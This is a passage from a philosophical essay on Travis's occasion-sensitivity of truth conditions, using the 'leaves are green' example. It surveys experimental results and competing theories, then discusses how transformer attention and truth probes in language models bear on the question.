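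If "green" were ambiguous, like "bank", it would need more meanings than one for surfaces and another for the natural colour of things. Davies borrows from Travis a series of kettles that might or might not count as black: aluminium coated in soot, aluminium painted black, cast iron glowing with heat, cast iron with white enamel on one side, and cast iron with brown grease stains. Each kettle would call for a further distinction, and it is hard to believe that a child who learns "black" learns a separate meaning for every one.

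Vagueness is a different matter. A vague word such as "green" has borderline cases, like a leaf between green and yellow, but Pia's paint would be no use to the botanist even if it were clearly green.

The most serious alternative is implicature, the philosopher Paul Grice's term for what a speaker conveys indirectly. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone at a party says, "That guest is thirsty", to suggest offering him some champagne. Similarly, Pia may be truthfully telling the botanist that the leaves are green while falsely suggesting that they are suitable for the study. A contextualist can answer that a botanist who opened the parcel would deny that the leaves were green, rather than just complain of a misleading hint. But this answer again relies on a judgement about the case, which someone who thinks Pia spoke truly will not share.

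Travis allows some exceptions to occasion-sensitivity. Hansen gives the example of saying that the number four is even, which seems true whatever the purpose of the conversation.

### The argument in numbered premises

The case of the leaves supports the following argument:

1. "The leaves are green" has the same meaning when Pia says it to the photographer and when she says it to the botanist.
2. The leaves are in the same condition both times.
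3. What Pia says to the photographer is true, and what she says to the botanist is false.
4. If the meaning of a sentence and the condition of the world together determined whether it was true, two uses that were alike in both respects would have the same truth value.
5. Therefore, meaning and the condition of the world do not together determine truth.

The argument is valid. If the truth value were a function *f*(*m*, *w*) of the meaning *m* and the world *w*, the same *m* and *w* could not give two different results. But the conclusion is weaker than occasion-sensitivity. It also holds for "I am hungry", whose truth value depends on who is speaking. In that case the truth value is a function *f*(*m*, *w*, *c*) that also takes in the context *c*, and the meaning of "I" specifies which feature of *c* matters. To get to occasion-sensitivity, a contextualist has to add two steps:

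6. No rule in the meaning of the sentence determines, from features of the occasion, what counts as green on that occasion.
7. Therefore, the meaning is not a function from contexts to truth conditions.

The second premise holds because the story stipulates that the leaves stay the same. The first is less secure. Ziółkowski (2021), in *The Context-Sensitivity of Color Adjectives and Folk Intuitions*, points out that biologists may use "green leaves" in a technical sense, for leaves that contain chlorophyll and can photosynthesise. The leaves of a Japanese maple are green in this sense even when they look russet. A reader who takes the botanist to be using the technical sense is treating the case as an ordinary ambiguity, and may also think that Pia's leaves are green in that sense.

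Another of Travis's examples, which Hansen quotes, avoids this complication. Hugo and Odile have white plaster walls painted beige. When they are choosing a rug and Hugo says that the walls are beige, he speaks truly. Later, the building superintendent is looking for walls made of beige plaster, which emits poison gas, and Hugo tells him the same thing. Travis judges that Hugo now speaks falsely, and "beige" has no technical sense that could explain the change.

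The argument depends mostly on its third premise, and Travis's evidence for that premise is how he and his readers react to the stories. Hansen worries that readers react as they do partly because Travis has told them what to think. In another example, the only milk in the refrigerator is a puddle at the bottom. Odile tells Hugo, "There's milk in the refrigerator", first as he looks sadly at his black coffee, and again when he is supposed to have cleaned the refrigerator. Travis counts the first remark as false and the second as true. But a reader who had not seen this verdict might well say that both remarks are true and that the first is unhelpful.

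Hansen's worry has some experimental support. The philosopher J. L. Austin described a man who is hurrying to quell a riot and drives over a child's go-cart. Austin said the man did so intentionally but not deliberately. Hansen and Emmanuel Chemla gave people the story with Austin's verdict, the opposite verdict or no verdict. Reversing the verdict reversed people's answers, and those who saw no verdict did not agree with Austin.

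### Experiments on speakers' judgments

Hansen and Chemla (2013), in *Experimenting on contextualism*, tested stories like Travis's without telling participants what to conclude. Four stories involved colour words, four involved the word "know", two involved other expressions and one was a control. Each story had four versions, which differed in the occasion and in whether the speaker used a positive or a negative sentence. All 39 participants judged all 44 versions, using a slider to show how far they agreed that the speaker's claim was true.

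The occasion affected these judgments in the direction contextualists predict, clearly for the colour words but only very slightly for "know". Ziółkowski reports that later large studies did not confirm contextualists' predictions about knowledge. One worry about the design is that, after a few dozen stories, participants may have noticed what was changing and begun to answer accordingly.

Ziółkowski therefore repeated the four colour stories with 1,128 people, each of whom saw only one story. In his version of the leaves story, a friend wants green leaves either for a stage set or for a chemistry study. In the first experiment, 732 people read both versions of a story one after the other, and Ziółkowski could compare separate groups by looking only at the version each person read first. In the second, 396 people saw both versions side by side. Participants rated their agreement that the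 speaker's claim was true from 1 to 5. The table gives the average rating where contextualists expect "true", then the average where they expect "false".

| Story | First version read only | Both versions side by side |
|---|---|---|
| **Leaves** | 3.62, 2.65 | 3.87, 2.46 |
| **Walls** | 4.75, 4.15 | 4.76, 4.18 |
| **Kettle** | 4.58, 4.03 | 4.12, 4.29 |
| **Apples** | 3.30, 3.98 | 3.96, 3.77 |

On average, ratings of the sentence about the leaves differed between the two occasions as Travis predicts. When separate groups saw the two versions, the difference was 0.62 of a standard deviation, conventionally a medium effect. The rating for the walls fell but stayed well on the "true" side. The kettle and the apples showed no reliable effect when the same people saw both versions, and with separate groups the difference for the apples was the opposite of the one predicted.

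The averages also don't show how few people changed their minds. In the first experiment, 61% gave the same rating on both occasions, and only 14% went from agreeing to disagreeing. In the second, the figures were 69% and 14%. These figures pool all four stories, so the share who switched was probably higher for the leaves alone. Even so, the results don't show the near-universal switch that Travis's presentation might lead one to expect.

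In *Truth-conditional variability of color ascriptions*, Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz tested Agustín Vicente's proposal that the variation comes from the noun, because "leaves" can mean leaves as they look or leaves as they are by nature. If so, the variation should disappear when Pia says only "These are green". Each of the 431 participants read one occasion and one wording. With the noun, the average rating was 3.63 for the stage set and 2.52 for the chemistry study. Without it, the averages were 3.78 and 2.36, so the difference was no smaller.

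Participants may have mentally added the noun "leaves". To check, the researchers gave 178 people the chemistry version with "These are green" and later asked which sentence Pia had used. Of those who had judged her claim false, 26.2% wrongly remembered the word "leaves", compared with 21.3% of those who had judged it true. The difference could be due to chance. False memories are only indirect evidence of what people had in mind when they judged the sentence, so this result counts against Vicente's account without refuting it.

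In the same study, 57.9% of participants judged Pia's claim false and 42.1% judged it true. This is a problem for the view that meaning and the state of the leaves settle the truth value, because it implies that many competent speakers got a simple sentence wrong even though they had all the facts. It is also a problem for Travis's view that the reaction of a reasonable judge settles it, since the occasion seems to leave reasonable people divided.

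The argument needs only one pair of occasions on which the truth value really differs, and the leaves example is a fairly good candidate. The experiments give much weaker support to the general thesis that nearly all words behave this way. Extending that thesis to "lives in" or "believes" requires evidence about those words.

### Variables hidden in the sentence

Jason Stanley rejects the sixth premise, that no rule in the meaning selects the truth condition. In "Context and Logical Form" (2000), he argues that context affects truth conditions only through elements of a sentence's grammatical structure, some of which speakers do not pronounce. For example, "Every time John lights a cigarette, it rains" can mean that it rains wherever John is when he lights up. The place varies with each occasion, which Stanley takes as evidence that "it rains" contains an unpronounced variable for a place.

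Zoltán Szabó suggested something similar for colour words, with a variable for the part of the object that must have the colour. Pia's sentence would then mean "The leaves are green in part *P*". For the photographer, *P* would be the outer surface, and for the botanist it would be the tissue underneath. Daniel Rothschild and Gabriel Segal, in "Indexical Predicates" (2009), do without a separate variable and treat "green" itself as an indexical, so that it applies to different things in different contexts.

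A contextualist can accept that there is a variable and still ask what gives it a value. The rule for "I" picks out the speaker, but no equally simple rule picks out a part of a leaf. Even a value might not be enough. Suppose that *P* is the outer surface, and that the leaves look green under the photographer's lamps and grey in daylight. The value of *P* does not settle whether they are green on the outside. A second variable for the lighting would help, and a third for how long the colour has to last, but Searle thought such additions would never end. Rothschild and Segal's account lets us state that "green", in a given context, applies to whatever counts as green there. This is a good compositional rule, but a person sorting leaves could not use it to decide which ones count as green.

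### A minimal proposition and many things said

Herman Cappelen and Ernie Lepore, in *Insensitive Semantics* (2005), deny that "green" or "tall" is context-sensitive. They hold that "The leaves are green", said of given leaves at a given time, always expresses the proposition that the leaves are green. This proposition is minimal because it includes only what the words and a short list of indexicals contribute. They add that a speaker says indefinitely many things with a single sentence. Pia tells both friends that the leaves are green, but she may also tell the photographer that they look green and, falsely, tell the botanist that they are naturally green. Travis's judgments would then concern these further claims, not the minimal proposition.

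MacFarlane, in *Semantic Minimalism and Nonindexical Contextualism*, objects that if there is such a proposition, there should be an answer to when it is true. His niece Chiara is seven years old and four and a half feet tall, and he considers what it would take for her to be "just plain" tall. If being tall compared to something is enough, then she is tall, because she is tall compared to an ant. By the same reasoning, she is also just plain short, as is nearly everyone else. Cappelen and Lepore list other possibilities, such as being taller than the average of all objects that have height, and admit that each has problems. They leave the choice to metaphysicians because they think a theory of language need not explain what tallness is.

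MacFarlane accepts this division of labour but thinks it misses the difficulty. He imagines someone watching ants on a pavement who remarks that one of them is big and later, as it squeezes through a crack, that it is small. A minimalist then asks whether the ant is just plain big or just plain small. If minimalism were right, the question would have an answer, even if nobody knew it. But "I don't know" seems as misplaced a reply as "big" or "small".

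Emma Borg, who also defends minimalism, holds that understanding a sentence's truth condition does not require being able to tell whether it is satisfied. This would explain why speakers cannot answer the question, but not why they refuse to treat it as a proper question, which is the fact MacFarlane relies on. Minimalists might reply that speakers are confused about their own words. But MacFarlane points out that Cappelen and Lepore rely on speakers' habits elsewhere, for example when they note that people freely report one another as having said that Chiara is tall, whatever she is being compared with. It would be awkward for them to trust speakers in one case and not in the other.

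### A standard of what counts as green

MacFarlane has his own way of keeping a single proposition. A proposition usually has a truth value relative to a possible world. He adds a second item, which he calls a counts-as parameter, so that it has a truth value only relative to a pair ⟨*w*, *k*⟩. Here *w* is a world, and *k* is a function that assigns to each property a rule for which things have it in which worlds. For Pia's leaves, this gives:

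"The leaves are green" is true at ⟨*w*, *k*⟩ if and only if the leaves are among the things in *k*(green)(*w*).

Let *k*₁(green)(*w*) contain whatever looks green in *w*, and *k*₂(green)(*w*) only what is green by nature. The photographer's context selects *k*₁ and the botanist's selects *k*₂. Pia expresses the same proposition both times, about the same world, but it is true relative to ⟨*w*, *k*₁⟩ and false relative to ⟨*w*, *k*₂⟩. The account also explains the exchange about the ant. The questioner recalls both remarks at once, which brings up two incompatible standards, so the context no longer selects either.

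The standard comes from the context in which someone uses the words, not from whoever judges them afterwards. This fits Travis's point about the squash ball, that a person can consistently hold that the answer to the newcomer was true and the remark about rebounding balls was false, without changing her own view of what to call round.

On this account, a proposition does not have a truth condition of its own, if a truth condition is a requirement on the world alone. The proposition that the leaves are green is true under different conditions relative to the standards *k*₁ and *k*₂. Someone who knew exactly which proposition it was would still need to know the standard to work out what would make it true.

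Contextualists can also ask how a context selects *k*. MacFarlane answers that it does so in complex ways that involve the topic of conversation and the speaker's intentions, which is close to what Travis says about occasions. MacFarlane accepts that his view can be seen as a way of making sense of radical contextualism. Davies still finds a disagreement, at least if the view is about what words mean. If Travis is right, a word's meaning can leave its application open even after the world and the value of *k* are fixed.

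### Contextual enrichment

François Recanati and Robyn Carston are also contextualists. They agree with Travis that the meanings of words do not settle truth conditions, and they try to describe the mental process that fills the gap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes two kinds of enrichment, using Kent Bach's terms. Completion adds what a content needs before it can be true or false. For example, "Mark is short" might become "Mark is short with respect to the average height of basketball players". Expansion adds to a content that already has a truth value. A teacher who says "There are no French girls" normally means that there are none in her class, although the literal content is that French girls do not exist.

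On Carston's account, a hearer would adjust the concept that the word "green" encodes in the leaves example. With the photographer, the hearer arrives at the concept GREEN\*, which applies to whatever looks green, and with the botanist at a narrower one, GREEN\*\*. Neither concept corresponds to an unpronounced variable in the sentence. The adjustment is grammatically optional, and hearers make it because it produces a sensible interpretation.

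Davies thinks it is a mistake to class these theories with Travis's. Recanati assumes that some mental items have meanings that are already contents, as do Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson, whose approach Carston develops. GREEN\* would be such an item, with no further question about what it applies to. Travis denies that any item, in language or in the mind, is like this. If he is right, whether a leaf that looks green only under lamps falls under GREEN\* will again depend on the occasion. Someone could accept Travis's view of words and still accept Carston's view of concepts, since whether the argument extends from words to thoughts is a separate question.

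### Understanding words without a rule

The standard objection to occasion-sensitivity is that it would make communication impossible. If the meaning of "green" and the context together do not determine what Pia says, it is unclear how the photographer knows what she has told him. Kaplan thought that people could not learn or use a language if meaning and context did not determine what is said, and Stanley has objected that they could not coordinate their actions as well as they do.

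Davies replies that a shared activity can fix a sentence's truth condition, as a rule was supposed to do. Words serve a purpose in the activity, and someone who understands the activity can work out what they must convey to serve it. The photographer knows that he and Pia are finding leaves for a picture, so he knows that looking green is what matters. Neither needs a convention that connects "green" with photography. This answer works best when both parties know what they are doing together, and it is less helpful to someone who finds the words without knowing what they were for.

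Davies, in *Communicating in Contextual Ignorance*, considers how much such a person can learn. In an example from Ray Buchanan, one of two students preparing for a party says, "Every beer is in the bucket". He might mean every beer they bought at the shop, or every beer for their guests, and nothing in the situation decides between these. But a hearer can be confident that the beers in the crates they bought are in the bucket with the ice, because this is part of every proposition he could plausibly have meant. Davies's notion of a part is stricter than logical consequence. If *P* is part of *Q*, every state of affairs that makes *Q* true must contain one that makes *P* true, every state that makes *P* true must be contained in one that makes *Q* true, and every state that makes *P* false must contain one that makes *Q* false.

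This works less well for the leaves. One candidate is that they look green, and another is that they are green by nature. Neither includes the other: Pia's leaves look green but are not green by nature, and an ordinary oak leaf painted red would be green by nature but not look green. Both candidates entail the weaker claim that the leaves are green in one way or the other, but that claim is not part of either, because the leaves' being green by nature would make it true, and this is not part of the state of their looking green. A hearer who does not know the occasion can still infer the weaker claim, but she cannot work out from it whether to collect the leaves for an experiment. A reader who finds "Greg lives in Italy" in a thought log, with no sign of whether tax or birthday presents are at issue, is in much the same position.

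The table lists what each account needs to get from "The leaves are green" to a truth condition. Every account also requires knowing which leaves and what time the speaker is talking about.

| Account | What the sentence provides | What has to be added |
|---|---|---|
| **Hidden variables or indexical predicates** (Stanley; Rothschild and Segal) | A structure that marks where context contributes | A value for each variable or indexical |
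| **Minimalism** (Cappelen and Lepore; Borg) | A complete minimal proposition | Nothing for that proposition, but the speaker's purposes for the other things she says |
| **Relative truth** (MacFarlane) | A proposition that is true or false only relative to a standard | The standard of what counts as green |
| **Enrichment** (Recanati; Carston) | Encoded concepts that a hearer can adjust | The adjusted concepts |
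| **Occasion-sensitivity** (Travis) | Limits on what the words can describe | The occasion, and a reasonable understanding of what the words require on it |

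## Whether the argument applies to internal states as well as to words

Travis's examples are about things people say, whereas a decoded sentence is only a label for a vehicle and can be less specific than the vehicle itself. Suppose a model has one pattern of activations for people who have a home in a country and another for people who pay tax there. A method whose only formula for such cases is LivesIn(Greg, Italy) would output it for both patterns. The formula would leave open whether having a flat in Milan is enough for Greg to count as living in Italy, but each pattern would settle this, so researchers could solve the problem with more specific labels.

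This reply to the contextualist works only if the vehicle has a truth condition that does not depend on an occasion. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that human thoughts must have such truth conditions, even if spoken sentences do not.

### Fodor's case for explicit thought

In 1975 Fodor proposed that people think in a language of thought. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that, on this view, believing or wanting something means standing in a relation to a mental representation, and thinking is a causal process that operates on the form of these representations, much as a computer program operates on symbols. Mental representations are therefore vehicles, and if Fodor is right about them, something similar might hold for the vehicles in a language model.

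Fodor agreed with contextualists that spoken sentences are often inexplicit. Someone who says "It is three o'clock" does not say whether it is afternoon. A hearer can ask which the speaker meant, and the answer depends on what the speaker was thinking. But if the thought had the same gap, something else would have to fill it. If that were another representation with gaps of its own, the same problem would recur without end. Fodor concluded that thought has to be explicit even though language does not.

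Fodor's second argument is about compositionality. A system of representation is compositional if the content of a complex representation depends only on the contents of its parts and how they are arranged. Compositionality would explain how people with finite minds can understand endless new combinations. According to Krempel's summary in *Can Compositionality Solve the Thought-or-Language Problem?* (2019), Fodor held that at least one of thought and language must be compositional, and that if only one is, it does not get its content from the other. He argued that language is not compositional and concluded that words get their content from thoughts.

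Fodor's notion of compositionality requires the simplest representations to have the same content in every context. If the concept GREEN could mean either "looks green" or "is green by nature", depending on the occasion, it would have no fixed content to contribute to the thought that the leaves are green. Fodor also found it absurd that a thinker would have to consult the context to find out which of the two thoughts she was having, as a listener does to find out what a speaker means.

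Contextualists can answer these arguments. A thinker always thinks on some particular occasion. The botanist thinks about green leaves while planning an experiment, and her purpose can guide her without her having to look it up. This also stops the regress, since her activity fills the gap rather than another representation. A compositional truth condition of the kind Davies describes can leave open whether paint counts, and thought could be compositional in the same way. The ability to form new combinations does not obviously require anything stronger.

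### Travis on concepts and their instances

Travis (2008), in *Occasion-Sensitivity*, extends his thesis about words to representations in the head. A concept such as being green is general, so it has to apply to many particular leaves, some painted, mouldy or faded. Having the concept does not settle in advance which of these leaves count as green, whether a word or a pattern of brain activity carries the concept.

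In another of Travis's examples, Pia asks Max whether an impoverished student has a desk. Max replies that it depends on whether a door laid over two stacks of milk crates counts. If Pia has never thought about doors and crates, her mental representation of a desk may not settle the question. The answer depends on what else she believes and wants. The door and crates count if she is worried that the student has nothing to write on, but not if she is thinking of respectable furniture.

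Part of the disagreement arises because "thought" can mean either a vehicle that carries a content or the content itself. Travis claims only that a vehicle does not have a single content built into it, not that contents are inexplicit. Contextualists disagree with one another about this. Carston, for example, agrees with Fodor that sentences in the language of thought have fixed truth conditions.

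If Travis is right, better labels will help only to a limited extent. If researchers replaced LivesIn with HasHomeIn, they could still ask whether a flat that Greg visits for eight weeks a year is a home. The new formula excludes some cases that the old one left open, but whether the vehicle itself distinguishes between the remaining cases depends on the model, whatever label researchers choose.

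### Fixed truth conditions and changing acceptance

A proposal from 2017 accepts Fodor's fixed contents and explains Travis's cases by the thinker's goals. It starts from the set of possible worlds in which a proposition *p* is true. For the proposition that the leaves are green, this set includes worlds where they are green by nature, worlds where someone has painted them and worlds where they are green with mould. Each of these groups of worlds is a truth-maker, that is, a way for *p* to be true. A thinker with a goal *g* also has a kind of map, which sorts the truth-makers into those that would help her achieve *g* and those that would not. This gives two conditions:

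*p* is true at a world *w* if and only if *p* is the case at *w*.

A rational thinker with goal *g* accepts *p* as true at *w* if and only if *p* is the case at *w* and *w* belongs to a truth-maker that helps achieve *g*.

| | Green by nature | Russet, painted green | Russet, unpainted |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"The leaves are green" is true** | yes | yes | no |
| **The photographer accepts it** | yes | yes | no |
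| **The botanist accepts it** | yes | no | no |

On this account, Pia tells the botanist the truth, and the botanist is wrong to deny it. But the mistake is useful, because someone who accepted painted leaves as green would spoil the experiment. The account may also help explain Ziółkowski and Zyglewicz's finding that people were split over Pia's claim to the chemist. Perhaps some participants judged whether the claim was true and others whether to accept it, though the experiment did not test this.

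One difficulty is negation. The botanist accepts "The leaves are not green", which is false on this account. The second condition therefore covers only positive sentences, and a thinker can accept negative sentences that are false.

A more serious difficulty is that the truth conditions become very weak, since any way of being green is enough. The proposal also counts "Mary lives in Paris" as true if she lives in Issy-les-Moulineaux, just outside the city limits, although people with stricter purposes will not accept the sentence. By the same reasoning, it may be true both that Greg lives in Italy and that he lives at sea, and Pia's leaves may be both green and russet. This is close to MacFarlane's objection that his niece would be both just plain tall and just plain short.

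If the proposal is right, "Greg lives in Italy" in a thought log has a truth condition that does not depend on the occasion. But to predict what the system would do with this belief, one would also need to know the system's goal and map. Chalmers's sample log lists goals but not the ways of being true that each goal excludes. The proposal also creates a problem for probes that label statements true or false. If a model's internal states reflect acceptance in this sense, a probe trained on them might detect whether a statement serves the current task rather than whether it is true.

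### What attention does to the word "green"

Fodor's theory requires simple representations that have the same content wherever they occur. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, has something similar at its lowest level. Each token in its vocabulary has an embedding, a list of numbers fixed in training. "Green" has the same embedding in every text, apart from any information the model adds about its position. But from the first layer onwards, a mechanism called attention mixes information from other tokens into each token's representation.

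Let *x*ᵢ be the activation for token *i* as it enters a layer. The layer multiplies it by three grids of learned numbers, *W*_Q, *W*_K and *W*_V, to get three new lists, which researchers call the query, the key and the value:

*q*ᵢ = *W*_Q *x*ᵢ  *k*ᵢ = *W*_K *x*ᵢ  *v*ᵢ = *W*_V *x*ᵢ

The layer then scores token *i*'s query against the key of each token *j*, in the same way as one scores an activation along a direction. It converts these scores into weights, and uses the weights to average the values:

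*α*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

*o*ᵢ = Σⱼ *α*ᵢⱼ *v*ⱼ

Here *d* is the length of the key, and dividing by √*d* keeps the scores from growing too large. The exponential makes every weight positive, and dividing by the sum of the exponentials makes the weights for token *i* add up to 1. In models that generate text from left to right, the sums cover only token *i* and the tokens before it.

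For example, suppose the only tokens are "painted", "leaves" and "green", and the query for "green" gives them scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √*d*. The weights are then about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the values are (3, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), the output for "green" is about (2.1, 0.6). If "painted" is replaced with "watered", which has a score of 0 and a value of (0, 3), the output becomes about (0.2, 2.0), although the embedding of "green" has not changed.

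One attention head performs this calculation. A layer has many heads, each with its own learned numbers. It combines their outputs, adds the result to *x*ᵢ and passes each token's activation through a small network. The next layer repeats the procedure.

Consider the text "Pia painted the russet leaves. A botanist phoned, wanting leaves to study. Pia said they were green." In an early layer, the activation for "study" may take up information from "botanist", and the one for "green" may take up information from "painted". In a later layer, "green" may take up information from "study", including what "study" got from "botanist". The activation for "green" could then contain information about both the paint and the botanist's purpose. The mechanism makes this possible, but whether it happens in a given model depends on the training.

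The order of the text matters too. If the botanist phones only after Pia has said that the leaves are green, a model that reads from left to right has already computed the activation for "green", so the call can't affect that activation. The model can still use the information at later tokens, but a probe that reads the activation for "green" would miss it.

### Grindrod's transformer theory

The attention mechanism seems to fit contextualism, since it changes every word's initial representation. In *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, Grindrod (2026) asks which theory of meaning fits the mechanism best. He assumes that transformers interpret the sentences they receive, and that a word's interpretation is the activation that attention produces for it. He suggests that someone who doubts this can still treat a transformer as a scientific model of an interpreter, which may show how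 interpretation could work even if human interpretation works differently.

Grindrod argues that the resulting "transformer theory" differs from every established position. Stanley, for instance, lets context affect truth conditions only where the structure of the sentence has a place for it. But attention can change the embedding of "green" even if that structure has no place for a part of a leaf. Attention changes practically every embedding in every text. GPT-3, for example, has 96 layers with 96 heads in each, so an embedding is very unlikely to pass through all of them unchanged. The contextualists seem to be right that context has such widespread effects.

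Radical contextualists also hold that the standing meaning of a word is not the right kind of thing to be part of a truth condition. Grindrod rejects this for transformers. A token embedding is a list of numbers as long as the activations that attention produces, and it already contains information about meaning. In BERT, an older transformer, the embeddings closest to that of "horse" include those of "horses", "dog" and "cattle". He also cites an experiment with Word2vec, an earlier system that gives each word a single list of numbers. When researchers used these lists as a transformer's token embeddings, the transformer classified documents as accurately as before.

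Minimalists such as Cappelen and Lepore also believe in standing meanings for words, so the theory is closer to their view on this point. But they also need a standing meaning for each whole sentence, and Grindrod finds no obvious place for one in a transformer. He compares "Birds fly" on its own with "London is the capital of England. Birds fly." The activations for "Birds" and "fly" will differ between the two texts, even though the sentence about London has nothing to do with birds. It may be possible to recover something common to both texts from the activations, but he leaves this open.

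Cappelen and Lepore also argued that communication would be impossible if radical contextualism were true. Grindrod points out that their argument would begin to look weaker if an artificial system worked in a radically contextualist way and still gained some of the abilities that communication requires. On his account, transformers don't quite fit that description, but they show that a system can produce coherent text while adjusting every word to its context. This is evidence about what is possible, but it doesn't show that people understand one another in the same way.

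The argument about the format of embeddings is less convincing. A list of temperatures could have the same length as a token embedding without representing the same kind of thing. The neighbours of "horse" show that words with similar uses have similar embeddings, but not that the embedding of "green" determines whether painted leaves are green. Travis denies that the word's meaning determines this, and he could accept everything Grindrod reports about embeddings and still hold that they leave truth conditions open.

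Attention also uses one process for several kinds of context dependence that philosophers distinguish. In BERT, the embedding of "rock" is close to those of "stone" and "cliff" but also to those of "pop" and "punk". Attention has to turn this one embedding into an activation suited to geology or to music, as it would have to adjust "green" for the photographer or the botanist. "Rock" is ambiguous, while "green", according to Travis, is not. If the same mechanism handles both, we cannot tell from a change in activation which kind of context dependence a word has.

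Travis denies that the meaning of "green" contains a rule leading from occasions to truth conditions, and a transformer doesn't refute him just by being a computer program. Once training has fixed the network's weights, the activation *a* for "green" is a function of the text *t*, so that *a* = *f*(*t*), and this may look like such a rule. But *f* depends on all of the network's weights, which together are hardly the meaning of one word. Its input is a text, not an occasion, and its output is a list of numbers, which is a vehicle for content and not yet a truth condition.

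### Co-text and occasion

A word's co-text is the text that surrounds it. Durt's *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* distinguishes co-text from context in a broad sense, which also includes the situation in which someone uses the word, the purpose of the text and the world that speakers share. An occasion is part of this broad context. The photographer's lamps and the botanist's laboratory belong to the occasion, whether or not anyone writes about them.

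Durt argues that language models have only co-text and therefore do not understand language. The computer scientist Christopher Manning holds that models learn meanings from the connections between words. He gives the example of a person who learns something about what the word "shehnai" means by hearing that a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt replies that the description helps her only because she already understands words such as "Indian" and "oboe", and that a system with only relations between words would have no such starting point.

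He also thinks that adding sensors to a model would give it only more co-text, meaning data related to other data. This seems too strong, since one could equally say that a brain receives only nerve signals. But his distinction does not depend on this claim. Even if a model's states are connected to the world in some further way, the text it is given may still leave out the purpose that matters.

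Durt considers it more useful to ask how far co-text can make up for missing context. He thinks it can do so to a remarkable extent, because people wrote the training text on real occasions, which left patterns in it. His argument is conceptual and he offers no measurements, but the story of the leaves shows where one might expect co-text to succeed and where it must fail.

If the text states the purpose, as in "She needs leaves for a study of leaf chemistry", attention can carry information from those words to "green". This is the easiest case, but the statement of purpose is also language, and it doesn't mention leaves that someone has bleached and dyed green all the way through, or leaves that are green only because of algae. A model could have learned in training that chemists would reject these too, and that would supply what the words leave out. There may also be more than one purpose,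 since a novelist who asks a model to continue Pia's story has a different purpose from the botanist's.

In other texts the purpose is only implied. Suppose Pia packs the leaves in a cool box and addresses it to a university laboratory. Texts that mention cool boxes and laboratories are usually about samples, so a model could adjust "green" much as it would if the text had mentioned chemistry. This inference relies on the occasion being typical. If the laboratory wants the leaves to decorate its summer party, painted ones will do, and a model that follows the usual pattern would apply the wrong standard.

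When the purpose is absent, the model has only the sentence "The leaves are green." It still computes a definite activation, and it will give an answer if someone asks whether painted leaves count as green. That answer may reflect the most common use of "green" in the training text, or the wording of the question. Neither the definite activation nor the answer shows that the activation had a definite truth condition before anyone asked.

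An internal state may have a truth condition even when no purpose has been stated. A lost hiker who says "It is raining here" says something about the place where she is, although she could not name it. Similarly, an occasion might settle the truth condition of a model's internal state even if the model has no information about that occasion. Whether it does depends on what gives internal states their content.

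### When the activation varies and when the truth condition varies

The activation for "green" changes with the co-text because of how attention works. It does not follow that this variation settles a truth condition, or that the model has worked out which standard of greenness applies.

Grindrod's "Birds fly" example shows that the activations for a sentence can vary while its truth condition stays the same. Putting a sentence about London before "Birds fly" changes the activations for "Birds fly", but presumably not its truth condition. Some variation reflects the topic, the position in the text or the style, so a researcher who finds a difference between two activations still has to show that it is a difference in content.

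The truth condition might also vary while the activation stays the same. The photographer and the botanist might each type "Pia says the leaves are green. Should I collect them?" into the same model, with no other text. The network would compute the same activation for both, because the input is the same. If the truth condition depends on what each user wants the leaves for, that activation has two truth conditions. This would be a case like Travis's, with an activation in place of the sentence. Fodor could reply that the model represents the same thing both times and only the users differ. That reply is consistent, but it implies that what the model represents need not match what either user was asking about.

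How common such cases are depends on what researchers count as the vehicle. If it is the whole activation, the same vehicle rarely occurs in two different texts, because almost any change in the earlier words alters some of the numbers. The representation for the photographer and the one for the botanist would usually be different vehicles, and each might have its own fixed content, like Carston's adjusted concepts. But researchers use probes to find something that recurs. Feng and colleagues, for example, gave each country a single direction, which their probe uses in every text. A direction for "green" found in this way could be present in both of Pia's conversations, and Travis could then ask whether it has the same truth condition in each.

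Researchers could look for evidence on this by copying the activation for "green" from a story about a botanist into an otherwise identical story about a photographer, then asking the model which leaves to send. If the model's answer now excluded painted leaves but still included naturally green ones, the copied activation would contain something that affects what the model treats as green. They would need to rule out that the activation had merely introduced the topic of botany, perhaps by also asking about the green paint on a laboratory door. A positive result would show only how the model sorts the kinds of leaf tested. A theory of content would still have to explain why sorting them this way makes the vehicle true of some leaves and false of others.

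## Experiments on how context changes decoded truth values

Researchers have measured how a model's activations for a sentence change with the surrounding text, mostly using truth probes, which classify statements as true or false from the activations alone. A probe might score "Greg lives in Italy" higher in one text than in another for different reasons. The first text may contain evidence, such as Greg's Italian tax return. The second may present the sentence as a line from a novel, which calls for a different attitude. The texts may differ in an irrelevant way, such as length. Or the sentence may have a different truth condition in each text, because one comes from a tax inspector and the other from a friend with a birthday present to send. Only a difference in truth conditions would bear directly on occasion-sensitivity.

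### How a truth probe works

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark built a truth probe from two averages: the average activation for a set of true statements and the average for a set of false ones. The truth direction *θ* is the difference between them:

*θ* = (average for true statements) − (average for false statements)

To score a new statement with activation *x*, one subtracts the overall average *m*, measures how far the result points along *θ*, and converts this to a number between 0 and 1:

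*p*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*θ* · (*x* − *m*)))

For example, suppose the averages are (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 2) for false ones. Then *θ* is (2, −1) and *m* is (2, 1.5). For a new statement with activation (2.5, 1), the sum is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.5) = 1.5, which gives a score of about 0.82.

The calculation behind this score ensures only that the direction runs from the average false statement to the average true one. Any other difference between the two sets, such as how often people repeat the statements, also contributes to the direction. Researchers still often treat the score as the model's degree of belief in the statement.

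A model may even develop a truth direction because of the text that surrounds statements in its training data. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, trained a toy single-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to occur together. Training on such data pushes a model to distinguish true statements from false ones, because the distinction helps it predict the text.

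Marks and Tegmark selected some of their statements to be uncontroversial and unambiguous. This makes the labels reliable but leaves out the kind of sentence that interests Travis. One later collection includes "The inventor Edwin Herbert Hall lived in the U.S." Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, added "the inventor" to such sentences to make clear whom the name refers to. The label "true" still depends on an unstated assumption about what counts as having lived in a country.

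### Evidence from premises and passages

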